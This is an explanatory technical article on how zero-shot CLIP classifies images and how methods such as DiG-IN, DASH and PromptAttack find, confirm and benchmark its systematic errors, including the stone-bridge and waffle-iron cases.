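# Finding and confirming systematic errors in zero-shot CLIP

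## How zero-shot CLIP classifies images and what counts as a systematic error

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a text matches an image. OpenAI released it in 2021, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Its best-known use is zero-shot classification. A user lists some class names, and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose name fits it best, with no training on labelled examples of those classes. This works well on average. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the documentation released with the code, reports that the model matches the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

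A classifier with good average accuracy can still fail consistently on some kinds of images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) found in *DiG-IN* that a zero-shot CLIP classifier labels stone arch bridges "steel arch bridge". Someone who runs that classifier on an archive of old stone bridges will get the same wrong label repeatedly, and could not have predicted this from its ImageNet accuracy. Finding such failures and confirming that they are real requires knowing how CLIP chooses a label and what counts as an error.

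### From a class name to a label

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until an image and its own caption get similar embeddings. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each step, the training program computes the similarity of every image with every caption in a batch of N pairs. N of these N² similarities belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to mismatched ones. The loss falls when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images. This kind of loss is called contrastive, which is what the C in CLIP stands for.

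CLIP measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To build a classifier, the user writes a class prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a viaduct", and the text encoder embeds it. The image encoder embeds the image. The program then takes the cosine similarity s_k between the image and each class prompt k, multiplies it by a scale factor (usually called the temperature) and converts the results, the logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. CLIP learns the scale during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, the value that OpenAI's example code uses:

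p_k = exp(100 · s_k) / Σ_j exp(100 · s_j)

If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to one class prompt and 0.27 to another, the logits are 30 and 27. With only these two classes, the first is e³ ≈ 20.1 times as probable as the second and gets about 95% of the probability. If its lead in similarity were 0.01, it would get 73%. Very small differences in similarity therefore produce confident predictions. Adding more classes lowers the top probability somewhat. If another 998 classes each had a similarity of 0.20, they would together get about 4%, and the first class would drop to 91%.

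The probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities. Similarities of 0.20 and 0.17 also give 95%, even though similarities that low can occur when neither text describes the image. Using OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) found in *What could go wrong?* that the average similarity between their images and a large set of sentences, most of them unrelated to any given image, was about 0.17. A probability of 95% from a zero-shot CLIP classifier therefore means only that one class prompt scored higher than the others on the list, and that prompt may still describe the image poorly.

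The wording of the prompts matters too. For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of 80 prompts per class, such as "a photo of a big ..." and "a photo of a small ...". Any error attributed to "CLIP" is therefore specific to a set of trained weights, a class list and a set of prompts, and anyone who reports one should record all three. The bridge error, for instance, comes from a ViT-B-16 model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images, and not from one of OpenAI's models.

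The same embeddings can be used for retrieval, which means searching a collection of images without labels or keywords. A user embeds all the images once, then embeds a query, which can be text or another image, and retrieves the images whose embeddings lie closest to it. Augustin and colleagues used retrieval to look for real counterparts to their findings. They sent queries such as "an image of arch bridge" to a retrieval service for LAION-5B, a collection of several billion web images, and got back photographs on which the classifier made the same mistakes.

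### When a mistake is systematic

Every classifier makes mistakes, and most of them are of no interest one by one. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, give a definition that picks out the ones that matter. Let z be a subgroup, that is, a set of images with some property in common, and f the classifier. The risk R_f(z) is the classifier's average loss on the subgroup. In the simplest version the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the risk is just the error rate. The baseline risk R_B(z) is the part nobody could avoid: the loss that would remain if one knew the true probability of every label for every image. The score of a subgroup is the difference,

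R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z).

Suppose a classifier mislabels 35% of the images in each of two subgroups, bridges in thick fog and bridges in plain daylight. Even an ideal observer would get 30% of the fog images wrong, but only 1% of the daylight images. Subtracting the ideal observer's error rate from the classifier's gives scores of 0.05 for fog and 0.34 for daylight, and we learn much about the classifier only from the daylight subgroup. Metzen and colleagues rank subgroups by this score and count the top ones as systematic errors if their scores are high enough. They don't set a threshold, so each study has to choose and justify one.

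Other researchers compare the subgroup with the rest of the data instead. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires accuracy to be at least ten percentage points lower inside the subgroup than outside it. Csurka and colleagues use a margin below the average over all images, and *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) uses a margin below the accuracy on the whole class. These comparisons are easy to compute, but the foggy bridges could count as a systematic error under all of them. Subtracting the baseline risk is better, but nobody can measure that risk directly. Metzen and colleagues therefore choose subgroups whose images should clearly belong to a single class, and treat R_B(z) as zero. For an error found another way, that assumption needs checking, in practice by asking people whether the right answer is clear.

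The formula alone is too broad, because any imperfect classifier is wrong on every image in the set of its own mistakes. Metzen and colleagues therefore also require that a large share of the images have in common a concept that a person can recognise. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, an ordinary trained classifier, not CLIP, was right on 82% of fox images overall, 48% of images of foxes standing in dry grass and 35% of images of white foxes in a zoo. Someone can test the claim about white foxes in a zoo by photographing more of them, but a list of the classifier's mistakes doesn't describe what new images to collect.

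A classifier may also miss objects that belong to a class, or give the class's label to images of something else, which is a false positive. Eyuboglu and colleagues give an example of each. Models for detecting collapsed lungs often miss the condition in patients who have no chest drain, because the models have come to rely on the drain, and a bird detector reports birds in empty skies. Metzen and colleagues define a separate risk for misclassification into a chosen target class, measured only on images that do not belong to that class.

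The bridge error is both a miss for "viaduct" and a false positive for "steel arch bridge", so the rates are easy to mix up. Augustin and colleagues report that the zero-shot CLIP classifier labels 14% of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts "steel arch bridge". This is a miss rate for the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set. It is not the error rate on stone arch bridges in general, and it doesn't show how many of the images CLIP labels "steel arch bridge" are really of stone bridges. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists 50,000 validation images for the 1,000 classes, or fifty per class on average, so 14% is only about seven images.

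Still, seven out of fifty viaducts is a lot for one wrong class, and the classifier sometimes gives the wrong class a high probability. In one ImageNet photograph shown by Augustin and colleagues, "steel arch bridge" gets a probability of 0.82 and "viaduct" 0.18. At a scale of 100, that is a difference of only 0.015 in similarity. In a photograph from LAION-5B, the wrong class gets 0.99. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on the shape of the arch and that the viaducts it misclassifies are narrow stone bridges. If so, the errors are concentrated in a subgroup of viaducts, and the error rate there is probably well above 14%.

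### The forced choice among fixed labels

The softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, and the list usually has no entry for "none of these". The classifier therefore returns a class even when the image shows something that is not on the list. Radford and colleagues saw this as a hazard of the design, since "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result".

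They also showed that CLIP's classifications can depend heavily on the list of labels. In one test, they had CLIP classify photographs of faces using a list that included crime-related terms and names of animals, and it assigned those labels to a worrying number of young people. When they added the label "child", without changing the photographs or the model's weights, the number dropped sharply.

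The errors that Augustin and colleagues found differ in whether a correct label was available. Besides the bridges, their classifier labeled waffles "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon", and the words "space bar" in front of a starry background "space bar" (in ImageNet, the key on a keyboard). All four look like the same fault, in which the classifier chooses a label because the image matches part of the class name, or its words in some other combination. But ImageNet has a correct label for a stone arch bridge, which Augustin and colleagues count as a "viaduct", and the classifier chose a different one. ImageNet has no class for waffles, so any label would be wrong, and "waffle iron" is arguably the most reasonable one available.

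The formal definition also fails here, because R_f(z) compares the output with the correct label, and no correct label exists for waffles. A waffle classified as "waffle iron" can still count as a false positive if "none of the classes" is allowed as a true answer when labelling the images. Such false positives are a real problem for some users, such as a shop that wants pictures of waffle irons. The obvious first remedy is to add "waffle" to the list and check the results. Somebody has already done the equivalent for the bridges, and it did not help. A study that pools the two cases into one error rate therefore mixes a flaw in the model with a gap in the list.

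The bridge case is also somewhat ambiguous. In everyday English, a viaduct is a long bridge on a row of arches, and many people would hesitate to use the word for a single stone arch over a stream. Among ImageNet's labels, "viaduct" clearly fits such a bridge better than "steel arch bridge". But the less a bridge looks like a typical viaduct, the closer it comes to the waffle case, so labelers need a rule for these photographs before they start.

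Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled images face the same forced choice. Augustin and colleagues generated pictures of empty wine glasses that one such model labelled "goblet" and another "red wine". They count both answers as wrong because the pictures show no ImageNet object. Unlike theirs, CLIP's list of classes is only text that anyone can rewrite in a minute, so gaps in it are easy to create or repair.

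### What a labelled test set leaves out

Looking for patterns in a classifier's mistakes on a labeled test set can miss systematic errors, because the subgroups most likely to cause errors are also the least likely to be in the set. Metzen and colleagues make this point about any finite sample, and ImageNet has only fifty validation images per class. If a subgroup makes up one in 200 photographs of its class, the chance that fifty random photographs contain none of it is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%. A subgroup ten times as common would appear about two or three times, which is too few to estimate an error rate. The validation set can also reveal hardly any false positives from objects outside the class list, such as waffles, because nobody collected images of them for it.

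Earlier automated methods mostly worked from such labelled data. Domino (Eyuboglu et al.) takes a trained classifier and a labelled dataset. It embeds every image with CLIP or a similar model, then fits a mixture model that divides the images into groups. Each group has its own centre in the embedding space and its own mix of correct labels and of predictions. A weight controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to closeness in the embedding space. A group whose labels are mostly "bird" and whose predictions are mostly "no bird" is a group of errors. Without the correct labels, the mixture model could not separate groups of errors from groups of correct predictions. Domino then looks for the phrase whose text embedding best matches what distinguishes the group.

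To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 cases with known weak subgroups in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases they made a subclass rare in the data, and in others they tied the class to an irrelevant feature or corrupted some labels. Domino found 36% of the weak subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed almost two thirds of them even though every case had a weak subgroup whose images were in the labelled data, and even the "rare" subclasses made up between 1% and 10% of a class. CLIP only supplied the embeddings, so these tests didn't measure how well Domino finds CLIP's own errors. If CLIP's embeddings blur a distinction, it may be hard to find by looking in those embeddings.

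PRIME, from Rezaei and colleagues, starts from words rather than clusters. A tagging model lists what each image shows, and PRIME tries combinations of up to four tags and keeps those on which accuracy drops sharply. This works well with plenty of data. On a dataset of 88,400 images in only 17 classes, it returned 132 weak subgroups in under five minutes, and about 86% of them still showed a drop of at least 25 points on images the search had not used. But it discards rare tags and requires at least 30 images in a group, which is more than half of a typical class in ImageNet's validation set.

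Csurka and colleagues use the model's confidence instead of labels. They treat low-confidence images as hard and high-confidence images as easy, and their method describes in words what sets the hard ones apart. This helps where the model has low confidence, but it would be little help with the stone bridge that got 0.99 for "steel arch bridge", because that photograph would count as easy. The method also still needs a set of images that contains the subgroup.

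So a search for rare errors has to go beyond the labelled images at hand, and any subgroup it reports is only a candidate error until somebody has confirmed it on real photographs. Screening comes first and removes candidates that are artifacts of the search, for example because a generated picture does not show the intended object. People then label a confirmation set of real photographs and count how often the classifier is wrong. If the error rate is ordinary, or the right answer is unclear, the candidate was a false discovery. If the error holds up, the next step is to propose a cause and test it. Augustin and colleagues found the bridges and the waffles in the initial search, by generating images on which CLIP and a second classifier disagree.

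## Generating images on which CLIP and another classifier disagree

A search that generates its own images is not limited to photographs that someone has already collected. But a person writing prompts for a text-to-image model would think to request a stone arch bridge only if they already suspected that CLIP makes errors on such bridges. DiG-IN, the method with which Augustin and colleagues found the bridge error, needs only a class name to start from. It adjusts the inputs of an image generator until CLIP gives the resulting picture a high probability for that class and a second classifier gives it a low one.

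DiG-IN changes only the generator's inputs, so every result is an image that the generator can produce. Changing the pixels directly would be simpler, but it tends to produce adversarial examples, in which a faint pattern, often invisible to a person, flips the classifier's answer. We learn little from such images about how the classifier behaves on ordinary photographs.

### How the generator's inputs determine the image

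A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing noise over a series of steps. At each step, a neural network called the denoiser predicts the noise to remove. It learns to do this by training on real images with random noise added. DiG-IN uses Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model that works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, called the text conditioning, which the denoiser uses at every step.

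Call the starting noise z_T and the finished latent z_0. A latent partway through the process is a mixture of the two ingredients,

z_t = √α_t · z_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where ε is noise and α_t rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as generation proceeds. DiG-IN moves from one step to the next with a procedure called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models). DDIM takes the denoiser's prediction of the noise, ε̂, and solves the equation for the clean latent:

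ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

It then mixes this estimate with the same predicted noise at the next, lower noise level:

z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · ẑ_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂

For example, if α rises from 0.36 to 0.64 in one step, the weight on the clean latent rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the weight on the noise falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

DDIM adds no new noise during sampling, so the same inputs always give the same picture. Some other samplers draw new random numbers at every step, so the same starting point can lead to different pictures, and a change in a classifier's output might come from that randomness.

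One more input matters. Stable Diffusion often follows a prompt too loosely, so the denoiser makes two predictions at each step. One uses the text conditioning C, and the other uses the null text ∅, which is the embedding of an empty prompt. The sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̂ = ε(C) + w · (ε(C) − ε(∅))

DiG-IN sets w to 3, so the picture is a fixed function of the starting latent, the text conditioning and the null text. Every operation between these inputs and the pixels is differentiable, and so are the classifiers applied to the pixels. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used to train neural networks, can therefore be used to calculate how a small change in any input would change the classifiers' probabilities.

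DiG-IN also gives every sampling step its own copy of the text conditioning and the null text. With 25 steps, the search adjusts 51 arrays of numbers: one latent, 25 text conditionings and 25 null texts. Most combinations of values for these arrays don't match any prompt a person could type.

### Searching for a disagreement

Let f be the zero-shot CLIP classifier, g the comparison classifier, y the chosen class and x the generated picture. DiG-IN looks for the inputs that maximise

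p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x).

If both classifiers give "steel arch bridge" a probability of 0.95, the score is 0. If CLIP stays at 0.95 and the comparison classifier drops to 0.02, the score is 0.93. Maximising CLIP's probability alone would mostly produce typical steel arch bridges, which CLIP classifies correctly. Subtracting the comparison classifier's probability pushes the search away from these images. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a high score shows only that the classifiers disagree.

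With the settings that Augustin and colleagues list for this experiment, the search runs as follows.

1. Choose a class and draw a random starting latent. Encode the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, encode the empty prompt, and copy both for each of the 25 sampling steps.
2. Run the 25 DDIM steps and decode the result into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.
3. Cut 16 random crops out of the picture and add a little Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.05) to each.
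4. Pass the crops through the classifiers and average the difference between their probabilities for the class.
5. Backpropagate from this average through the classifiers, the decoder and all 25 sampling steps to the 51 input arrays.
6. Update the inputs with Adam, a standard optimiser. The step size is 0.025 for the text conditionings and null texts and 0.00025 for the starting latent.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the inputs have had 15 updates, then generate the final picture from them.

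Backpropagation normally needs the intermediate results of the whole computation, and 25 sampling steps produce more of them than a graphics card can hold. DiG-IN uses gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. The gradients are still exact, but the search takes longer. Generating one image takes 50 denoiser evaluations, two for each sampling step. One search for one class runs for 15 rounds, which takes 750 evaluations. Recomputation raises the total to roughly 1,500, about thirty times as many as an ordinary image needs, without counting the backward pass.

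The crops and noise are meant to discourage adversarial patterns. The generator already makes such patterns less likely, but changes nobody can see can still raise the score. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions should stop working when the picture is cropped and slightly noisy, whereas a stone bridge remains recognizable. Augustin and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a house finch and the gradient for the class "gold finch". The gradient was scattered over the picture without crops or noise, but concentrated on the bird when averaged over altered copies. Noise ten times as strong as the setting above made the gradient too coarse to use. These examples don't show how often an adversarial pattern still works despite the crops and noise.

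There is also some evidence that the search can find a known difference between classifiers. Earlier research had found that robust classifiers, which are trained to resist adversarial examples, rely more on shape and less on texture than ordinary ones. Augustin and colleagues searched for pictures that a robust classifier would accept and an ordinary one would not. The objects kept their shapes but became smooth and cartoon-like. When the researchers swapped the two classifiers, the pictures gained texture and the shapes changed.

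### The four candidate errors

For the CLIP experiment, Augustin and colleagues used the ViT-B-16 model trained on LAION-2B as f and a ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled images, as g. They show results for four classes: "waffle iron", "steel arch bridge", "wooden spoon" and "space bar". Each search began with Stable Diffusion's picture of the class and ended with an image of something else that CLIP still labelled with the class name.

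In two of the searches, the final picture matched only part of the name. The search for "waffle iron" produced waffles, and the search for "steel arch bridge" produced a stone arch bridge. In the other two, the picture combined the things named in the wrong way. For "wooden spoon", the table was wooden instead of the spoon, and for "space bar", the words themselves appeared against a background of outer space. Augustin and colleagues also found real photographs that produced the same errors, although few for "space bar".

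They think the errors most likely come from the text embeddings of compound class names. A zero-shot classifier represents each class only by its name. If the embedding of "waffle iron" lies close to those of waffle images, CLIP will give these images a high score for "waffle iron", whatever a waffle iron looks like. The ConvNeXt learned each class from photographs and doesn't use the names, so the word "waffle" can't cause this error.

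This explanation fits all four pictures, but the search doesn't test it, and at least two of the pictures have another plausible explanation. The ConvNeXt also gave some of the real waffle photographs a high probability for "waffle iron". Augustin and colleagues suspect that waffles often appear in ImageNet's training photographs of waffle irons. The ConvNeXt never saw the class name, so the name can't fully explain the mistake, and CLIP may also have learned the association from photographs that show both. The "space bar" picture contains the class name as text, so CLIP may be matching those words, whether or not the stars are there.

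A separate benchmark gives the explanation some general support, because contrastive models confused compound nouns with their parts more often than people did. In *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Compound Nouns?*, Kumar, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) collected 400 compound nouns such as "lab coat". For each noun, a model has to choose between an image of the thing itself and one image for each of the two words. CLIP chose correctly for 78.25% of the nouns and OpenCLIP for 83.90%, compared with 96.25% for people and 33.33% for random guessing.

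Kumar and colleagues also changed the text while keeping the images and weights fixed. When they added example captions written by GPT-4 to the prompts, CLIP's accuracy rose to 86.50%, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the text. When they reversed the two nouns, accuracy fell to 41.00%. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that CLIP treats a class name as an unordered bag of words, because "coat lab" would then work as well as "lab coat".

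The benchmark doesn't measure how often a zero-shot classifier will make errors of this kind, because it compares one text with three images, while the classifier compares one image with a list of texts. A model could always rank a waffle iron above a plate of waffles for the text "waffle iron" and still label the waffles "waffle iron", because no name on ImageNet's list fits them better. The benchmark also excludes three-word names such as "steel arch bridge".

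DiG-IN can't supply an error rate either. It updates each picture 15 times to increase the disagreement, so a high probability on the result doesn't indicate how confident CLIP usually is on similar photographs. Augustin and colleagues also don't say how many classes they searched before choosing these four, which could be typical of what the search returns or the best of several hundred attempts. Finally, someone has to interpret each picture. Somebody looked at the bridge and decided that the stone mattered, but it could have been the width, the setting or the shape of the arch.

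### Choosing the comparison classifier

The search uses the comparison classifier's predictions in place of the missing labels, so its results are only as reliable as those predictions. Whether a disagreement is an error by CLIP depends on whether the image really shows the class.

| The picture shows the class | CLIP's probability | Comparison classifier's probability | What happens in the search |
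|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | Low | High score: a false positive by CLIP |
| No | High | High | Score near zero: CLIP's error stays hidden |
| Yes | High | Low | High score, but CLIP is right |
| Yes | Low | High | Negative score: the search moves away from CLIP's miss |

Waffles that both classifiers call "waffle iron" belong in the second row. If the comparison classifier has the same weakness as CLIP, the two won't disagree on the error, so another CLIP model would probably be a poor choice for finding mistakes that all CLIP models share.

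The third row is a source of false discoveries. Augustin and colleagues compared a ConvNeXt-B with a ViT-B, a vision transformer also trained on ImageNet, and searched in both directions for "tabby cat". Only the ViT gave the class a high probability for a close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes, and only the ConvNeXt did so for a more distant view with the eyes missing. If both pictures do show tabby cats, the classifier that gave the low probability missed the cat each time. When the comparison classifier makes such a miss in a search for CLIP's errors, someone who trusts it will report an error that CLIP did not make.

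The last row shows that the search targets one type of error at a time. For CLIP, Augustin and colleagues report searching only for false positives, images to which CLIP assigns too high a probability for a class. They found a miss for "viaduct" only because the false positive for "steel arch bridge" happened to belong to another ImageNet class. To search for misses deliberately, one would swap f and g and start from the class that CLIP might overlook.

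A low probability from the comparison classifier doesn't mean that it recognised the object. Both models were wrong about the empty wine glasses, which one called "goblet" and the other "red wine". The objective uses the probability of only one class, so it doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one. Recording the comparison classifier's top label for every result would at least show whether it was right.

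To test how much the choice of the second classifier mattered, Augustin and colleagues repeated the CLIP searches with a ViT-B in place of the ConvNeXt-B and found the same kinds of error. The CLIP model's image encoder is also a vision transformer, so the disagreement can't be due only to differences between transformers and convolutional networks. They attribute the errors to the zero-shot classifier extending each class to many images that don't belong to it, which classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet do not do.

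They go further and call the detected errors independent of the comparison classifier, but two comparison models are not enough to show that. Both learned ImageNet's classes from ImageNet's labels, so they share its conventions about what counts as a "viaduct", along with any accidental associations in its photographs. A stronger test would use a comparison model that learned the classes from other data. Without such a test, some of the detected errors could just be differences between how ImageNet and the web use a word.

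### What the method needs

Unlike methods that search a test set for weak subgroups, DiG-IN needs no labelled images or list of attributes to try. It does need gradients from both classifiers. These are easy to compute for CLIP models with public weights, but DiG-IN can't be used with a classifier available only through a service that returns labels or scores.

The search also needs a generator that can draw the images that expose an error. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that if Stable Diffusion can't depict a concept, the search may miss errors connected with it. They report that they did not encounter this in their evaluations, which is only mildly reassuring because a subgroup that the generator can't draw would not appear in the results. They did meet a related problem when they used the same generator to edit photographs of dogs. Stable Diffusion did not associate the word "Clumber"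 with a breed of spaniel and produced a person. The disagreement search also starts from a prompt containing the class name, so it could produce images of the wrong thing if the generator misinterprets that name.

This method may work especially poorly for compound names. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so if such encoders handle these names badly, the generator and the classifier may both process the same prompt incorrectly. The optimisation can move away from its starting prompt, but it has only 15 updates.

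The generator may also handle backgrounds poorly. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines diffusion models used as classifiers, which choose the text that lets the denoiser predict the noise best. On a test of dependence on backgrounds, they lost far more accuracy than an OpenCLIP model, although they were less prone to attaching an attribute to the wrong object. The paper suggests that similar failures may occur when the same denoisers generate images. If so, a generator would have difficulty separating an object from its usual surroundings, and errors that occur only in unusual surroundings would be among the hardest for DiG-IN to find. This is an inference from classification results, not a measurement of what the generator can draw.

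Augustin and colleagues also stress that the method requires a lot of computation. They suggested using a distilled generator, trained to produce an image in one to eight steps, and later built a method around one.

### A later version with an object detector

Other researchers have continued to use diffusion models to explain vision models. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, combines them with reasoning in text. The closest successor to the disagreement search is *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025). It looks for cases where models such as PaliGemma, which answer questions about images in text, wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether an object is visible. *DASH* was not tested on zero-shot CLIP classifiers.

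In DASH, an object detector replaces the comparison classifier. The search minimises

−log p("yes" | x) − log(1 − p_det(object | x)),

where p_det is the detector's confidence that the object is somewhere in the picture. This suits the purpose better than a second ImageNet classifier would. A detector can report that there is no waffle iron without having to choose another name for the waffles. Someone could try the same replacement in a search for CLIP's errors. But the detector in DASH, OWLv2, also receives the object's name as text, so one would have to check that it doesn't stumble over the same compound names as CLIP.

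Detectors also make systematic errors. For each of 380 objects, Augustin and colleagues labelled ten real photographs that DASH had returned as not containing the object. The object was present in 5.2% of these photographs, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. Most of the mistakes came from a few objects. For instance, the detector missed plush mice and coloured eggs, so DASH counted a correct "yes" from the question-answering model as an error.

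DASH also needs much less compute per image. Its generator uses a single denoising step, and 25 rounds of optimisation take about 50 seconds for PaliGemma on an A100 GPU, which makes it practical to run 50 searches for each object. A language model writes a different starting prompt for each search, with instructions to describe things that often appear near the object without mentioning the object itself. DASH therefore starts outside the class and doesn't have to move away from it, as DiG-IN does.

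The larger scale let Augustin and colleagues test whether optimisation finds more errors than the written prompts do. They used both the prompts and the optimised pictures as queries to retrieve real photographs. For PaliGemma, the prompts found 99,300 photographs with a false "yes", in 1,892 groups of similar images, and the optimised pictures found 221,700 in 3,895 groups. Some of the extra groups would have been hard to guess. For example, optimisation starting from a prompt about cracks in a rock produced a picture of beads, and PaliGemma then wrongly detected leopards in real photographs of beads.

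The comparison changes both the type of query, from text to images, and whether the query was optimised. Augustin and colleagues point out that text queries may fail to retrieve suitable photographs even when they describe the right thing. Retrieving with the images from before optimisation would separate the two effects. The optimisation does have the intended effect in individual examples. In a search for "pill bottle", it raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.21 to 0.87 while the detector's confidence stayed at zero.

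## Testing combinations of written attributes with generated images

DiG-IN and DASH use optimisation to find pictures that a model gets wrong, and a person then has to work out what those pictures have in common. In PromptAttack, by Metzen and colleagues, a person instead starts by writing down the properties that might matter, such as the colour of a car or the weather. A text-to-image model then draws the combinations, and the classifier's mistakes show which combinations are hard. PromptAttack needs neither gradients nor a comparison classifier, because the prompt for each picture already contains the correct label.

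PromptAttack starts from pictures of a class and looks for ones the classifier mislabels. It would find waffles labelled "waffle iron" only if somebody thought to ask for pictures of waffles.

### From a list of attributes to a ranking

The user chooses a class, some attributes and a few values for each attribute. A template turns every combination of values into a prompt, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". The generator draws several images for each prompt, and the classifier assigns each image x_i a probability f(y | x_i) for the correct class y. The score of a combination z is the median loss over its images:

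R_f(z) ≈ median_i (1 − f(y | x_i))

PromptAttack ranks the combinations by this score, and the highest-ranked are the candidate errors. To look for confusion with a particular wrong class, the user replaces the loss with the probability of that class. The user can reuse the same images for any number of wrong classes.

Metzen and colleagues use the median because some pictures will be out-of-class images, which do not show the object named in the prompt. The classifier is right to give that object's class a low probability for these pictures. Suppose that 3 of 16 pictures show no minivan and have a loss of 1, while the other 13 have a loss of 0.05. The mean loss is 0.23, which looks suspicious, but the median is still 0.05. The median does not help when most of the pictures for a prompt are out-of-class images.

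### Covering many combinations with few images

The number of combinations grows quickly. For minivans, Metzen and colleagues listed 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, or 18,720 combinations. Testing them all at 16 images each would take 299,520 images.

They reduced this number with combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering. It selects a small set of combinations that still includes every pair of values, or every triple, at least once. With two colours, two backgrounds and two viewpoints there are eight combinations, but four are enough to cover all the pairs:

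| Prompt | Colour | Background | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | City | Front |
| 2 | Red | Forest | Rear |
| 3 | White | City | Rear |
| 4 | White | Forest | Front |

Prompt 2 will reveal a failure on red cars in forests, but none of the four prompts will reveal one that occurs only when the car is also seen from the front. The technique relies on the observation that interactions among a few factors cause many faults. *VLTest* (2026) explains this and applies the technique to failures of vision-language models that involve both the image and the text.

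In the minivan study, Metzen and colleagues covered every triple of values with 1,230 combinations, which required 19,680 images. This is close to the minimum number of combinations, because colour, weather and background alone have 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 triples, and each needs its own prompt.

Testing fewer combinations can miss errors. An error that depends on three attributes may be tested only once, with a size and viewpoint that hide it. If an error requires particular values of all five attributes, there is only about a 7% chance that the combination is tested.

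### Whether the images cover the rare combinations

Naming the attributes in the prompt greatly changes what the generator draws. Metzen and colleagues tested this with five car colours, five backgrounds and four body types, which make 100 subgroups. They generated 40,000 images with the prompt "An image of a car." and another 40,000 with prompts that named each subgroup equally often. A zero-shot CLIP classifier then labelled every image by colour, background and body type.

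An even spread would give each subgroup 1% of the images. With the specific prompts, every subgroup got more than 0.5%, even at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. With the plain prompt, at least one subgroup got less than 0.01%, even at the upper end of its interval, which is fewer than four images in 40,000. Someone who used only the plain prompt would have almost no chance of finding an error on that subgroup.

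CLIP assigned about 89% of the images made with specific prompts to the requested subgroup, and at least 85% in every subgroup. But CLIP can get colours wrong. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested combinations of object and background colours, and when the object was black, white or grey and the background was not, CLIP gave the background's colour 99.74% of the time. It could therefore label a white car on a lawn as green. The 85% minimum suggests that this was not a big problem with these cars, but people should also check a sample of the images.

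### Scoring the search with a planted error

A search for systematic errors is hard to evaluate because nobody knows in advance which errors a classifier has. If the search finds nothing, the classifier may have no such errors, or the search may have missed them. Metzen and colleagues solved this by planting an error in a classifier and checking where PromptAttack ranked it.

Eyuboglu and colleagues had also planted errors to test Domino, but by training models on altered data, which takes a lot of computation and does not always produce the intended error. Adding a few text queries is enough to plant an error in a zero-shot CLIP classifier.

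The classifier in this benchmark has two class prompts, "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck". To plant an error on red vans in forests, the benchmark adds three queries, "An image of a red car", "An image of a car with forest background" and "An image of a van". The program computes the image's similarity to each query and puts the lowest value into the softmax as a third entry, next to car and truck. If the truck and the third entry together get more probability than the car, the classifier answers "truck".

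Because only the lowest similarity is kept, an image must match all three extra queries to trigger the error. Suppose a picture of a red van in a forest has a similarity of 0.27 to the car prompt, 0.24 to the truck prompt, and 0.29, 0.28 and 0.28 to the extra queries. The third entry is then 0.28, the car gets only 27% of the probability, and the classifier predicts "truck". If the van is in a city instead, the similarity to the forest query might be 0.21. This becomes the third entry, the car gets 95%, and the prediction is correct.

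Metzen and colleagues repeated this for 20 of the 100 car subgroups. Each time, PromptAttack ranked all 100, and a perfect search would put the planted subgroup first. A random ranking would put it at about 50 on average. They used the benchmark to choose PromptAttack's settings:

- With too few images per subgroup, the ranking was noisy. With 16 or more, it was very close to the best possible.
- A prompt weight multiplies the text encoding of the class name to strengthen its influence on the picture. A weight of 1.5 worked better than the default of 1.0, and larger weights made the results worse because they damaged the images.
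- Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than the newer versions 2 and 2.1. In the newer versions' pictures, the car's colour leaked into the background, or only part of the car had the right colour.
- Five sampling steps worked well, although the pictures looked poor. For the later experiments, Metzen and colleagues used 20.

For testing combinations of attributes, a picture that follows the prompt is more useful than a pretty one, and a newer generator is not necessarily better. It is less clear why the prompt weight has an effect. Metzen and colleagues think a higher weight makes the object appear more reliably, but they say they could not easily see what improved in the sample pictures.

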